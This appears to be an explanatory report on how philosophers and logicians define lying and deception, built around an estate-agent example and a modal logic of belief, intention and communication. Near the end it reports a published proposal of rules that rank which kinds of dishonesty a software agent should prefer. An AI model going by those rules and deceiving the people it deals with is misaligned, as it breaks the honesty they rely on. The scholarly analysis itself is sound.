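# Defining deception by the speaker's beliefs and intentions, and why a clean formal definition does not follow

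## Lying, deceiving and the notation for belief and intention

Deception is, roughly, bringing someone to believe something false. Philosophers have long argued about exactly which acts count as deception, and since the late 1990s logicians who study computer agents have tried to define it with a formula. Both groups have the difficulty that, on the usual account, whether an act is deceptive depends partly on what the deceiver believes and intends.

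A lie is a statement that the speaker believes false, made so that the hearer will believe it. An estate agent lies if he tells a customer that a flat is newly renovated, knowing that nobody has touched it in thirty years and wanting her to believe him. He deceives her only if she does believe him. Heidenreich (2016), in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, uses an estate agent as a running example and at one point has him lie about the parquet to a customer who is a skilled carpenter. She can see what the floor is worth, so he lies to her without deceiving her.

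The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) distinguishes the two by noting that "deceive" is a success verb and "lie" is not. A person can lie without deceiving anyone, just as a doctor can treat a patient without curing him.

A person can also deceive without lying. The estate agent may keep quiet about his experience and dress like a man with twenty years in the trade. Or he may make the true remark that the parquet shines, hoping the customer will conclude that it is of high quality. If she draws the conclusion he hoped for and it is false, he has deceived her.

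### The traditional definition of deceiving

On the traditional definition, to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. The speaker must intend the hearer to have the belief and must himself think it false. The hearer must actually have the belief, and it must in fact be false. The speaker's conduct must also cause the belief, so if the customer believes in the renovation only because a friend told her about it last week, the estate agent has not deceived her.

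The Oxford English Dictionary defines deceiving as "to cause to believe what is false", without mentioning the speaker's beliefs or intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that, under this definition, a white object that looks red in a certain light would deceive anyone who looks at it. The traditional definition excludes this case because it requires an intention, which an object cannot have.

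The traditional definition also excludes honest mistakes. Suppose that a second estate agent shows the same flat to a similar customer, behaving in the same way and using the same words, but the owner has misled him and he believes what he says about the renovation. Both customers form the same false belief, but by this definition only the first agent deceived his customer. Such a definition is speaker-relative, meaning that whether an act is deceptive depends on what the speaker believes and intends.

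In *A Formal Account of Dishonesty*, Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2014) point out that whether someone lies depends only on that person's beliefs and intentions, whereas deceiving also depends on the effect of the act. A formula for lying therefore needs to describe only the speaker's mind and what the speaker communicates. Even when deceiving is defined relative to the speaker, its formula must also describe the hearer's mind, a fact about the world and a causal connection.

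Philosophers dispute almost every part of the traditional definition, but it remains the usual starting point. *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* (2024) proposes replacing the deceiver's intention with the function of the behaviour, though it grants that most scholars require the intention. Thormann (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, still quotes the definition as the traditional one. Thormann also observes that writers on artificial systems often prefer behavioural definitions, which mention only observable conduct and its effects, because it is disputed whether such systems have beliefs and intentions.

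### Why logicians want a formula

In this literature an agent is anything that can believe, intend and communicate, whether a person, a robot or a computer program. Programs that trade or negotiate on someone's behalf exchange messages with programs written by others, and in an open system, which agents can join or leave freely, nobody can assume that the other agents are honest. The early languages for these exchanges relied on honesty anyway. Arcol, for example, required agents to assert only what they believed, and Sakama and colleagues repeat the complaint that this made it useless for electronic commerce and for negotiation generally. A designer who wants agents to guard against deception, or wants to forbid them to deceive, needs a definition of deception from which a machine or a mathematician can draw consequences.

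Ordinary propositional logic cannot express what a speaker believes or intends. It has letters for statements and signs for "not" (¬) and "and" (∧), and the truth of a compound statement depends only on the truth of its parts. If p stands for "the flat is renovated", then p ∧ ¬p is a contradiction. But an estate agent can say p while believing ¬p, and no contradiction follows. The truth of p also doesn't determine whether he believes it, because an honest agent and a dishonest one can have different beliefs about the same flat.

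The remedy is to add operators, signs attached to a statement to show an agent's attitude to it. Sakama and colleagues call their system BIC, after its operators for belief, intention and communication. With a for the speaker and b for the hearer, B_a p means that a believes p, I_a p that a intends that p, and C_ab p that a communicates p to b. We can now write the speaker's situation as C_ab p ∧ B_a ¬p, meaning that he communicates that the flat is renovated and believes that it is not.

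Operators can also be nested, which is necessary for expressing most of what matters about deception. A nested formula reads from left to right, one operator at a time.

| Formula | Read aloud |
|---|---|
| B_a ¬p | The estate agent believes that the flat is not renovated. |
| ¬B_a p | The estate agent does not believe that the flat is renovated. |
| B_b p | The customer believes that the flat is renovated. |
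| I_a B_b p | The estate agent intends that the customer believe that the flat is renovated. |
| B_b I_a B_b p | The customer believes that the estate agent intends her to believe that the flat is renovated. |

The top two rows are easy to confuse. An estate agent who has never asked about the flat's history satisfies ¬B_a p but not B_a ¬p, because he has no opinion either way. The bottom row describes a customer who has noticed that she is hearing a sales pitch. She may believe the pitch or dismiss it.

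Sakama and colleagues let C_ab cover any method by which a informs b of something, in words or otherwise, while Heidenreich explains the same operator as spoken communication or utterance. The expert's suit might count as communicating expertise on the wider reading but cannot on the narrower one, so whether the same formula covers the well-dressed impostor may depend on the reading. C_ab p does not imply that b believes p on either reading.

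### Possible worlds

So far the operators are abbreviations for English. To reason with them, logicians need a rule for when a formula such as B_a p is true, and nearly all of them use the one from Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 work. The idea, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) presents it, is that any attitude to a statement divides the possible situations, or worlds, into those compatible with the attitude and those that are not. A possible-worlds model is a set of worlds together with a record, for each attitude of each agent, of which worlds are compatible with it. Agent a believes p when p holds in every world compatible with a's beliefs.

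In a simple example with two worlds, the flat is renovated in w1 but not in w2, which is the actual world. The dishonest estate agent knows the flat is not renovated, so w2 is the only world compatible with his beliefs. Since ¬p holds in w2, B_a ¬p is true.

Before the speaker says anything, the customer has no idea about the renovation, and both worlds are compatible with her beliefs. She does not believe p, because p fails in w2, and she does not believe ¬p, because ¬p fails in w1. Once he speaks and she believes him, only w1 is compatible with her beliefs, so B_b p is true even at w2, where p is false. In a model, a false belief is a statement that holds in every world compatible with the believer's beliefs but fails in the actual world. A logic of knowledge rules this out by requiring the actual world to be among the compatible ones. BIC has no operator for time or change, so the customer's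 beliefs before and after he speaks need two separate models. Sakama and colleagues acknowledge that a temporal or dynamic logic would suit changes of belief better.

We evaluate a nested formula by applying the same rule twice. After the sale, B_a B_b p is true at w2 if B_b p is true in every world compatible with the estate agent's beliefs there. The only such world is w2 itself, and B_b p is true in it, so he believes that she believes him.

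Modelling an intention that fails takes a third world. In w1 the flat is renovated and the customer believes that it is. In w2 the flat is unrenovated, and the customer is the carpenter, who can see this and believes it. In w3, the added world, the flat is also unrenovated, but the customer believes that it is renovated. The estate agent's intention accords with w1 and w3 but not w2, since he wants the customer to believe what he told her and does not care whether it is true. Because B_b p holds in both w1 and w3, I_a B_b p is true at w2. But B_b p itself is false at w2, because the carpenter does not believe him. In this logic, then, someone can intend a belief without producing it, and any formula for lying or deceiving will need to allow for that.

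### The usual assumptions

Logicians restrict the records of compatible worlds because an unrestricted model would allow very strange agents. One restriction keeps beliefs consistent by requiring that at least one world is always compatible with what an agent believes. If there were no such world, every statement would trivially hold in all compatible worlds, so the agent would believe p, ¬p and everything else. BIC applies the same restriction to intentions and communication, so no agent in it intends or communicates a contradiction.

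The other restrictions concern self-awareness. If an agent believes something, he believes that he believes it, and if he does not believe it, he believes that he does not. The *Epistemic logics* lecture slides call KD45, the system that results from these assumptions about belief, "the" logic of belief, which suggests that the assumptions are standard. BIC extends this self-awareness to intentions, so an agent who intends something believes that he intends it, and an agent who does not intend it believes that he does not. If I_a B_b p is true, then the estate agent believes that he intends the customer to believe the flat has been renovated. BIC therefore cannot represent a speaker who hides his deceptive purpose from himself, though people may well do this.

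The possible-worlds rule also implies that agents believe all the logical consequences of their beliefs, because if p holds in every compatible world, so does everything that follows from p. Logicians call this logical omniscience. Under this rule, a customer who believes the estate agent's figures also believes every sum that follows from them, including those that would have put her off. The same rule applies to communication, so anyone who communicates a statement also communicates everything it entails. Sakama and colleagues describe omniscience as a fundamental difficulty of this kind of semantics and do not try to resolve it.

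### What a formal definition has to do

A definition in this sense is a single formula that is true in all cases of deception and in no others. Fallis sets the same standard for definitions of lying in *What is Lying*. To test a definition, we apply it to particular cases, often invented ones, and compare the result with the judgement a competent speaker would make. A formula for deception must be true of the dishonest estate agent and the customer who trusted him, and false of the agent's sincere colleague and of the carpenter.

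A formal definition of deception must do more than get the cases right. An operator D_ab p, stipulated to mean "a deceives b into believing p", would fit every case but explain nothing, because a reader would already have to know what deception is in order to apply it. The operators must therefore also have a clear meaning of their own, fixed by a rule such as the one for compatible worlds, and a reader must be able to understand them before settling what deceiving is. Belief, intention and communication are attractive building blocks for this reason, since they occur in honest dealings as much as in dishonest ones.

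Heidenreich turned these demands into a test by drawing up a list of conditions for lying and another for deceiving from the philosophical literature. The review faults a formula for omitting a condition or for adding a restriction that does not belong. Only one modal formula for lying passed, an earlier proposal by Sakama, Caminada and Herzig that joins C_ab p, B_a ¬p and I_a B_b p. No modal formula for deceiving passed, though several fell short by only one condition.

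## Choosing the conditions and the cases that test them

Heidenreich had to settle on a list of conditions before faulting a formula for omitting one, and philosophers do not agree on that list. Anyone writing a formal definition first has to decide whether a deceiver must act intentionally, what the deceiver must believe, whether the deceiver must be addressing the victim, and whether keeping someone ignorant counts as deceiving them.

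### Deceiving by accident or by mistake

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two examples of someone who causes a false belief without meaning to. In the first, Steffi believes there is a talk on Friday about the philosopher David Lewis and the Christians. She tells Paul the talk is on "Lewis and the Christians", and he takes it to be about C. S. Lewis. In the second, Steffi wrongly believes there is no philosophy talk on Friday. She tells Paul so, and he believes her. If Steffi deceives Paul at all, she does so inadvertently in the first example and mistakenly in the second.

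Demos, Fuller, Chisholm and Feehan, Adler and Gert hold that people can deceive inadvertently or mistakenly. Linsky, van Horne, Barnes, Carson, Saul and Faulkner hold that deception must be intentional, and Mahon, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, also includes intention in his definition. This second group uses "mislead" for causing a false belief, intentionally or not, and "deceive" only for doing so intentionally.

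Their main argument is that accidents and honest mistakes should not count as deception. *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* agrees, but would exclude these cases by looking at the function of the behaviour. One argument for the wider use starts from the hearer's position. Paul misses the talk whether Steffi lied or was wrong, and either way he learns something about how far to rely on her.

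In *Towards a Logical Analysis of Misleading and Trust Erosion*, the computer scientists Ismail and Attia start from the hearer because they want agents that can adjust their trust in a source. On their definition, an event is misleading when a source conveys one statement, that statement together with shared background beliefs suggests a second one, and the second is either false or one the source does not believe. The definition leaves out intention, which they record separately with three possible values: the source intends to deceive, intends not to deceive, or intends neither.

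One of their examples shows why the third value is useful. Steve tells Daphne and Ashley that there is a theory of computation quiz tomorrow. He has no idea whether there is one. He wants to make Daphne nervous and does not care about Ashley, who happens to be there. Ashley believes him, spends the night studying the wrong subject and fails a different quiz. If deceiving must be intentional, Steve has misled Ashley without deceiving her, even though he was trying to fool Daphne with the same sentence.

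Someone defining deception could follow Ismail and Attia and write one formula for misleading and another that adds the intention. The two camps would then disagree only about which formula defines "deceive". But that choice still affects how we judge a formula. If we require that a formula for deception not apply to the estate agent's sincere colleague, we have already sided with Linsky and Carson, because Chisholm and Feehan would allow that the colleague deceived his customer too.

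### Believing it false, or just not believing it

The traditional definition requires the deceiver to know or believe that the statement is false. An example from Van Fraassen challenges this. Michael has no belief about the condition of a bridge, but he convinces Gertrude that it is safe, and it happens to be dangerous. Many people would say that he deceived her. In a similar example from Barnes, Alyce puts a fake rabbit in Evelyn's garden, where a shy real rabbit also lives, to make sure that Evelyn will think she is seeing a rabbit. Evelyn sees the fake one and telephones Alyce to say that she is seeing a rabbit. Alyce can't know which rabbit Evelyn is looking at, so she does not believe that Evelyn is wrong.

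Carson's definition covers both examples. The deceiver must still intentionally bring the victim to believe a false statement p, but need only not believe p (¬B_a p), rather than believe it false (B_a ¬p). Since BIC requires beliefs to be consistent, anyone who believes ¬p does not believe p, so Carson's condition covers every speaker the traditional one covers, as well as those with no opinion on p. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites a second definition from the same book, which adds keeping a false belief alive but again requires the deceiver to know or believe that p is false. Anyone who cites "Carson's definition" therefore needs to say which one they mean.

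Mahon does not find the bridge objection compelling. A defender of the traditional definition could reply that Michael deceives Gertrude about his own opinion rather than about the bridge. If he assures her that the bridge is safe, she will probably conclude that he believes it is safe, and he knows that he does not. On this view, her false belief about the bridge is a further result that he did nothing to prevent. The reply works less well for Alyce, who gave no assurance.

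Carson's condition also has a problem that arises only when we write it with the possible-worlds rule. Suppose Michael has good reason to think the bridge is safe but is not certain. His beliefs are then compatible with at least one world in which it is dangerous, so by the rule he does not believe it is safe. If he tells Gertrude that it is safe, wanting her to believe him, and the bridge turns out to be dangerous, Carson's condition makes him a deceiver. Carson would presumably not want this result, since in ordinary English a person can believe something without being certain of it. His definition of lying offers "believes that p is false or probably false" as one option. Under that wording Michael would not count as a deceiver, but BIC has no operator for "probably".

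A man begging for money says that all his children need medical attention, but he has no children and therefore thinks the statement is neither true nor false. Mahon (2019), in *Contemporary Approaches to the Philosophy of Lying*, notes that Chisholm and Feehan distinguish believing something false from believing it not true, and accept either as the belief of a liar. BIC cannot represent the beggar's belief because it makes every statement true or false at each world, so the two beliefs are the same.

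### Whether the victim must be the addressee

The traditional definition of lying requires the speaker to make a statement to the person meant to believe it, but people can deceive without making a statement or addressing anyone. Kant described a man who tries to catch a thief by packing a bag as though he were going on holiday. Similarly, an unmarried person who wears a wedding ring can deceive others without saying anything to them.

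The victim may also be an eavesdropper. Mickey and Danny both believe that the F.B.I. is monitoring their telephone call. To fool the agents, Mickey tells Danny that the pick-up is at midnight tomorrow. C_ab p has a place for only one receiver, so a definer has to decide whether a communicates to everyone he knows is listening. If so, b can stand for the agents. Otherwise, the formula needs a third letter for the victim to cover this case.

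### Chisholm and Feehan's eight forms

Chisholm and Feehan (1977) distinguished eight ways of deceiving. A person can affect someone's beliefs in four ways, each either by acting or by omitting to act. The eight forms might look like this with the estate agent and his customer.

| Effect on the customer | By acting | By omitting to act |
|---|---|---|
| She acquires a false belief | He tells her that the flat is newly renovated. | He sees her reading the brochure for a renovated flat next door and lets her think it describes this one. |
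| She keeps a false belief | A friend has told her about a renovation that never happened. When she begins to doubt it, he shows her a forged invoice. | He knows what the friend told her and does not correct it. |
| She loses a true belief | She has heard that the flat is damp, and he talks her out of having any opinion about it. | He notices that she has forgotten about the damp and does not remind her. |
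| She fails to gain a true belief | He hides the surveyor's report. | He has the report in his bag and never mentions it. |

Chisholm and Feehan call the forms in the first two rows positive deception and those in the last two rows negative deception. Logicians have since written versions of these forms in symbols.

Several philosophers, including Carson and Mahon, accept that one can deceive someone by causing them to keep a false belief. Whether this has happened depends on what the person would have believed otherwise. The forged invoice deceives the customer because without it she would have given up her false belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions a weaker condition, which requires only that she would have been more likely to give it up.

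The negative forms are more doubtful. Mahon objects that they leave the victim ignorant rather than mistaken. Not knowing the capital of Estonia is different from thinking that it is Riga. In the film *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, a company erases its clients' memories of past relationships, and Mahon argues that this makes them ignorant without deceiving them. Chisholm and Feehan themselves concede that Augustine and Aquinas did not call hiding the truth deception. The possible-worlds model also separates ignorance from error, as it did for the customer before and after she believed the estate agent. Anyone who accepts the negative forms therefore has to give up the claim that every victim of deception has a false belief.

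Counting omissions as deception broadens the term even further, particularly because Chisholm and Feehan also drop the requirement of intention. Read literally, their definition would apply to an estate agent who forgot that the surveyor's report was in his bag, and to anyone who could have corrected a child's belief in Santa Claus but never thought to.

### Seven test cases

The following cases vary the conditions, and each has been a problem for at least one definition. Unless the verdict mentions another definition, "lie" has its traditional meaning of an untruthful statement made to someone so that they will believe it.

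1. The Wall. In Sartre's story of that name, Fascist guards question Pablo Ibbieta about where his comrade Ramon Gris is hiding. Ibbieta thinks that Gris is with his cousins and tells the guards, so that they will believe it, that Gris is in the cemetery. By chance Gris really is there, and the guards arrest him. Ibbieta lied, unless a lie must be false. Carson's definition of lying does include that condition, though he is prepared to drop it. Nobody who requires a false belief can say that Ibbieta deceived the guards about where Gris was, though he may have deceived them about his own opinion.

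2. Steffi's mistaken report. Steffi sincerely tells Paul that there is no talk on Friday, and he believes her, but there is one. She did not lie. Chisholm and Feehan, Demos and Adler would allow that she deceived him, while Linsky, Barnes, Carson and Saul would say that she only misled him.

3. The bridge. Michael, who has no opinion, convinces Gertrude that a dangerous bridge is safe. The traditional definition does not count this as deceiving, because Michael does not believe that the bridge is dangerous. Carson's weaker version does count it. So does Chisholm and Feehan's definition, which has no condition on what the deceiver believes.

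4. The double bluff about Pinsk. Pavel is going to Pinsk. He knows that Trofim distrusts him, so he truthfully says "To Pinsk", expecting Trofim to conclude that he is going to Minsk. If Trofim does conclude this, Pavel has deceived him with a true statement that he believes. In the joke from which the case comes, Trofim sees through the trick and calls him a liar, so Pavel only attempts to deceive him. Pavel does not lie in either version, although Davidson and some others call any statement made with an intention to deceive a lie.

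5. The answer about Valentino. John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. He has, but she also had a date with him the night before. Mary is attempting to deceive John, and if he concludes that she has not seen Valentino, she succeeds. On the traditional definition she doesn't lie. Meibauer disagrees, because he counts a truthful statement as a lie if the speaker uses it to imply something that she believes false.

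6. The eavesdropping agents. Mickey gives Danny a false time for a pick-up so that the F.B.I. agents listening in will believe it. If they do, he deceives them. He does not lie to them, because he is not addressing them. The dictionary definition of lying, "to make a false statement with the intention to deceive", has no such restriction and would make it a lie.

7. The carpenter. The estate agent lies about the parquet to the customer who is a carpenter, and she disbelieves him. He attempts to deceive her but does not deceive her. Ismail and Attia would still call the event misleading, since on their definition an event can be misleading even to someone who sees through it.

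These philosophers' only disagreement about whether the speaker deceives anyone is over Steffi and the bridge. Their other disputes are about lying. A formula for deception that gets The Wall or the carpenter wrong is therefore faulty by everyone's standards, but one that gets the bridge wrong may simply reflect a different choice.

The verdicts about lying can change if the speaker expects the hearer to distrust him. Chisholm and Feehan hold that a liar must assert something, which means stating it in conditions that he thinks justify the hearer in believing he is sincere. If the estate agent knows that the customer already takes him for a crook, this condition fails and he cannot lie to her. Carson finds it absurd that a notoriously dishonest person could not lie to people who he knows distrust him. Mahon points out a similarly awkward consequence, that Chisholm and Feehan would apparently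 have to say nobody can lie to the murderer in the familiar example who comes to the door and asks where a friend is hiding.

The two accounts of lying classify the triple bluff differently. Suppose Pavel is going to Minsk, and he and Trofim openly distrust each other. Pavel says he is going to Pinsk, expecting Trofim to suspect a double bluff and conclude that Pavel really is going to Pinsk. This is a lie on the traditional definition, since it doesn't matter how the speaker intends the hearer to reach the false belief. But it is not a lie on Chisholm and Feehan's definition, because Pavel is not asking Trofim to trust him. If the trick works, Pavel deceives Trofim on either account.

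### How people use the words

We test a definition against the judgements of competent speakers, and in 1981 Linda Coleman and Paul Kay collected those judgements for the English word "lie". They suggested that in a typical lie, the statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, and the speaker intends to deceive. They wrote eight short stories, one for each combination of these three elements present or absent, and asked people whether the character had lied. The case of Valentino is one of these stories. Respondents could answer that the character had lied, that the character had not lied, or that they couldn't say, and they rated how sure they were that others would agree. The two answers together gave a score from 1 (very sure it was not a lie) to 7 (very sure it was).

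If each element makes a statement more of a lie, then a story with all the elements of another and at least one more should score higher. The eight combinations yield nineteen such pairs. *「嘘」のプロトタイプ意味論* (2016), a post on the Japanese history-of-English blog hellog〜英語史ブログ, quotes Coleman and Kay's conclusion that all nineteen comparisons came out as they had predicted, eighteen of them significantly at the .01 level. The speaker's belief that the statement was false mattered most, followed by the intention to deceive and then actual falsity. Coleman and Kay concluded that "lie" has no list of necessary and sufficient conditions. They thought its meaning is a prototype, a typical example that actual cases resemble more or less closely.

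The order of importance does not hold for every language. In *Indonesians do not believe in lying*, Adha (2020) translated the eight stories for Indonesian speakers, making small changes such as replacing golf with chess, and analysed 102 people's answers.

| Story | Statement false | Speaker believes it false | Speaker intends to deceive | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone denies having eaten a cake | yes | yes | yes | 6.89 |
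| A guest politely praises a dismal dinner | yes | yes | no | 5.25 |
| A boy going to play video games names a shop that he wrongly thinks is on the way | yes | no | yes | 5.05 |
| A nurse confuses two patients' operations | yes | no | no | 4.59 |
| A girl feigns illness to miss a test and turns out to be ill | no | yes | yes | 3.27 |
| A woman avoids a question about her ex-boyfriend | no | no | yes | 3.22 |
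| A man calls in sick on the day of a match and really is sick | no | yes | no | 1.63 |
| A player truthfully says who moved a chess piece | no | no | no | 1.24 |

All four false statements scored higher than all four true ones. The nurse's statement, an honest mistake like Steffi's, scored 4.59, compared with 1.94 to 2.97 among American, Arab and Hungarian respondents. The statement by the girl who turns out to be ill, and so is in Ibbieta's position, scored 3.27, compared with 4.67 to 5.95 in other studies. Adha concludes that falsity matters most to Indonesians and that the speaker's belief may play no part. The second conclusion goes too far, because in each of the four pairs of stories that differ only in whether the speaker believes the statement false, the mean is higher when the speaker believes it false, by only 0.05 in one pair but by 1.84 in another.

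Each combination has only one story, so other details may affect the scores. Some Indonesian respondents mentioned how serious the nurse's error was. Adha, following Coleman and Kay, also excluded everyone who gave the wrong answer about the cake or the chess piece, which helps to ensure that those two stories come out at the top and the bottom. Adha reports that replications in Arabic and Spanish put the speaker's belief first. But according to the published summary of Hardin's *The Spanish notion of Lie* (2010), the order in Ecuadorian Spanish differed from the English one. Both reports could be right if only the second and third places changed.

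Even English speakers are divided about The Wall. Turri and Turri, in *Lying, Fast and Slow*, gave people stories with the same structure. In one story, Samantha thinks her colleague Allen is on a coffee break and tells the boss that he is meeting a client. In one version he is on a break, and in the other he happens to be meeting a client. Participants who had to answer quickly judged that the speaker had lied in 90% of cases when the statement was false but 59% when it was true. The figures were almost the same, 94% and 58%, for a second group who had to think for at least thirty seconds and knew they might have to justify their answers.

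The wording of the answer options greatly affects the results. In an earlier experiment by Turri and Turri, only 10% of participants called a deceptively motivated true statement a lie when they could answer that the speaker "tried to lie but didn't lie". Turri and Turri think that when the only choices are yes and no, some people answer "yes" to blame the speaker or to acknowledge how things seemed to him. Wiegmann, Samland and Waldmann object that the longer answers are unnatural and push people to consider whether the statement was true when they otherwise would not.

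There is less evidence about "deceive" than about "lie", and results for one word need not apply to the other, since only deceiving requires success. Isern-Mas and Hannikainen (2025), in *Self-Deception*, found that people treat intent, a change of belief and a motive as each sufficient but not necessary for self-deception. This fits Chisholm and Feehan's view better than Carson's, but supports it only weakly. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether anyone can intend to deceive himself, so people may apply looser conditions to self-deception than to an estate agent deceiving a customer.

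Usage data can refute a claim that competent speakers all judge a case the same way, and so can show that the case is too contested to use in deciding between two formulas. The data can't determine which formula is right when speakers are split. A formula in BIC is either true or false of The Wall, and can't be 59% true. Following the majority would give one result in English and another in Indonesian, and the English result would depend on which answers the researchers offered.

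The choice of conditions also depends on what the definition is for. A designer who wants to forbid computer agents from attempting deception needs conditions that an agent can check before it communicates, such as ones about its own beliefs and intentions. Someone who wants to count how many customers a misleading advertisement fooled needs to know what the customers came to believe and whether it was false.

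## Formalising the speaker's side alone

Sakama and colleagues use the operators of BIC to define lying, bullshit, withholding information and half-truth. Each formula describes only what the speaker believes, intends and communicates, and an agent can check whether the conditions hold before communicating.

### Four kinds of dishonesty

| Category | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | C_ab p ∧ B_a ¬p ∧ I_a B_b p | An estate agent who knows that a flat is unrenovated tells a customer that it is renovated, so that she will believe it. |
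| Bullshit | C_ab p ∧ ¬B_a p ∧ ¬B_a ¬p | A financial consultant who charges by the hour tells a client that stocks are the best investment, with no idea whether they are. |
| Withholding information | ¬C_ab p ∧ B_a p ∧ I_a ¬B_b p | A job applicant does not mention his criminal record, so that the employer will not believe he has one. |
| Half-truth | C_ab p ∧ B_a p ∧ I_a B_b p ∧ ¬B_a B_b q ∧ B_a B_b (p ⊃ q) ∧ B_a ¬q ∧ ¬C_ab ¬q ∧ I_a B_b q | John tells Mary that he has a permanent job, so that she will expect him to have a stable income, but he knows that the company is almost bankrupt. |

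Under the formula, the estate agent lies when he communicates p, believes that p is false, and intends the customer to believe p. Neither p nor B_b p is a separate condition, so he can lie whether or not the flat is renovated and whether or not the customer believes him. Shiffrin, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks it would be very odd if lying depended on how persuasive the speaker is or how credulous the listener is.

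The formula does not cover a liar who has no hope of being believed about p. In the encyclopedia's example, a crime boss, Maximilian, secretly believes that his henchman Alessandro is a police informant, and tells him that there are no informants in the organisation. Maximilian does not intend Alessandro to believe this, but he does intend him to believe that Maximilian believes it. Sakama and colleagues cover such cases with a second formula, which replaces I_a B_b p with I_a B_b B_a p. They call this "lying about truthfulness" and the original "lying about truth".

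The second kind of lie reduces to the first if we assume, as speech-act theorists often do, that anyone who communicates p also communicates that he believes p, written B_a p. Maximilian believes that p is false. Since his beliefs are consistent, he does not believe p, and since he is aware of his own beliefs, he believes that he does not believe p. He therefore meets the three conditions for an ordinary lie, with B_a p in place of p: he communicates B_a p, believes that B_a p is false, and intends Alessandro to believe B_a p.

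The philosopher Harry Frankfurt uses "bullshit" to mean talk unconnected to a concern with the truth. BIC defines it as talk about something on which the speaker has no opinion, which is not quite the same. A consultant who believes that stocks are the best investment, but would have recommended them anyway, is just as indifferent to the truth, yet the formula does not apply to him. The formula also has no condition on intention, because the consultant in the table doesn't mind what his client believes about stocks as long as the client takes him for an expert. A salesperson on commission who praises a product he knows nothing about wants the customer to believe him. Sakama and colleagues call this intentional bullshit and add I_a B_b p to the formula.

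Withholding information requires only silence, a belief and an intention. Sakama and colleagues follow Carson in distinguishing it from concealing information, which requires doing something, such as hiding a surveyor's report. Their formula for withholding also applies to a homeowner who does not tell a burglar where the valuables are. Carson considers withholding wrong only if the person is clearly expected to provide the information, has promised to, or has a professional duty to. BIC has no operators for expectations, promises or duties.

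The formula for half-truth is the longest because John relies on an inference that he expects Mary to make. The sign ⊃ means "if … then", p is the statement that he has a permanent job, and q is the conclusion that he will have a stable income. The first three parts make his statement sincere and intentional, since he communicates p, believes it, and wants Mary to believe it. He also believes that she accepts "if p then q", but does not believe that she already believes q. He believes that q is false, does not tell her so, and intends her to believe q.

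Under the possible-worlds rule, anyone who believes both p and p ⊃ q also believes q. So John cannot believe that Mary already believes p, since he would then have to believe that she believes q, which the formula rules out. The formula therefore describes John before he thinks his remark has had any effect. It also follows that nobody can tell a half-truth with a logically valid statement, such as "either I have a job or I don't", because in BIC everyone believes that everyone believes such statements. Sakama and colleagues say that a half-truth with a valid statement is consistent, but this appears to be a slip.

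Other consequences of the formulas agree well with ordinary judgements. If someone communicates p and intends the hearer to believe it, he is sincere if he believes p, lying if he believes ¬p, and intentionally bullshitting if he has no opinion. Exactly one of these applies to any such statement. Adding a truth to a lie does not stop it from being a lie. An applicant who can type but has no skill in technical writing lies if he claims to have both skills, because he believes that the combined claim is false, though this does not mean he lies about his typing.

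### Why the speaker can always tell

For each of the four categories, Sakama and colleagues prove that if the formula is true, the speaker believes that it is true. They call this property introspection. For a lie, the proof uses BIC's assumption that agents are aware of what they communicate as well as what they believe and intend:

1. The estate agent communicates p, so he believes that he communicates p.
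2. He believes ¬p, so he believes that he believes ¬p.
3. He intends the customer to believe p, so he believes that he intends this.
4. Anyone who believes several statements also believes their conjunction, so he believes that all three conditions hold. In other words, he believes that he is lying.

The proofs for the other categories also need BIC's assumptions about attitudes the agent lacks. The consultant has no opinion about stocks, so he believes that he has no opinion. Similarly, the job applicant believes that he has not communicated his criminal record.

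The same reasoning extends beyond these four formulas. A speaker-side formula is any formula built with "not" and "and" from parts that each begin with one of a's operators. For example, B_a B_b p is speaker-side because it describes what the estate agent thinks about the customer, but B_b p and p are not, because they describe the customer and the flat. The speaker always has a correct belief about whether a speaker-side formula is true.

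This result is only as plausible as its assumptions, which exclude speakers who hide their purpose from themselves. It also concerns the conditions in the formula rather than the English word, so John may recognise that he meets every condition for a half-truth and still think he has done nothing dishonest.

The assumptions are convenient for artificial agents because they let a designer give an agent rules it can apply to itself. Sakama and colleagues propose several rules for agents that are sometimes dishonest. An agent should never lie if it can achieve its objective by bullshit, should do neither if withholding information would be enough, and should do none of these if a half-truth would work. It should also tell no bigger a lie than it needs. A lawyer following this ranking might be willing to tell half-truths and withhold information for a client but not to bullshit or lie. The rules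 apply when the agent believes that each of two methods would work, whether or not that belief is true, so they too depend only on the speaker's side.

### Why no such formula can define deception

No speaker-side formula defines deception, because a speaker can be wrong about whether he has deceived someone but not about whether such a formula is true. We can prove this with a three-world model. The proof is original to this report, not taken from Sakama and colleagues, though its method has a precedent in work on knowledge.

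Let p again be the statement that the flat is renovated. The numbering of the worlds starts afresh.

| World | Is the flat renovated? | What does the customer believe? | Does the estate agent deceive her about the renovation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | That it is renovated | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | That it is renovated | No |
| 3 | No | That it is not renovated | No |

To complete the model, we need to specify which worlds each attitude "points to", meaning which worlds are compatible with it. In all three worlds, the estate agent's beliefs and intentions point only to world 1, while his communication points only to world 2. In worlds 1 and 2, the customer's beliefs point only to world 2, and in world 3 they point only to world 3.

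The model satisfies BIC's restrictions. Every attitude points to at least one world, so nobody has inconsistent beliefs or intentions. The estate agent's attitudes are the same in every world, so he cannot be mistaken about them. The customer's beliefs always point to a world where she has the same beliefs, so she isn't mistaken about her beliefs either. The argument doesn't use her intentions or communication, so we can let them point wherever her beliefs point.

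We can now check that the estate agent lies in all three worlds:

1. His communication points only to world 2, where the flat is renovated. C_ab p is therefore true in every world.
2. His beliefs point only to world 1, where the flat is not renovated. B_a ¬p is therefore true in every world.
3. His intentions also point only to world 1. The customer believes p there, because her beliefs in world 1 point only to world 2, where p is true. I_a B_b p is therefore true in every world.

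He deceives her about the renovation only in world 1. We have to stipulate that she believes him there because of what he said, since BIC cannot express this. In world 2 she believes what he told her, but it is true, as Ibbieta's lie turns out to be in The Wall. In world 3 she does not believe him, as in the carpenter's case.

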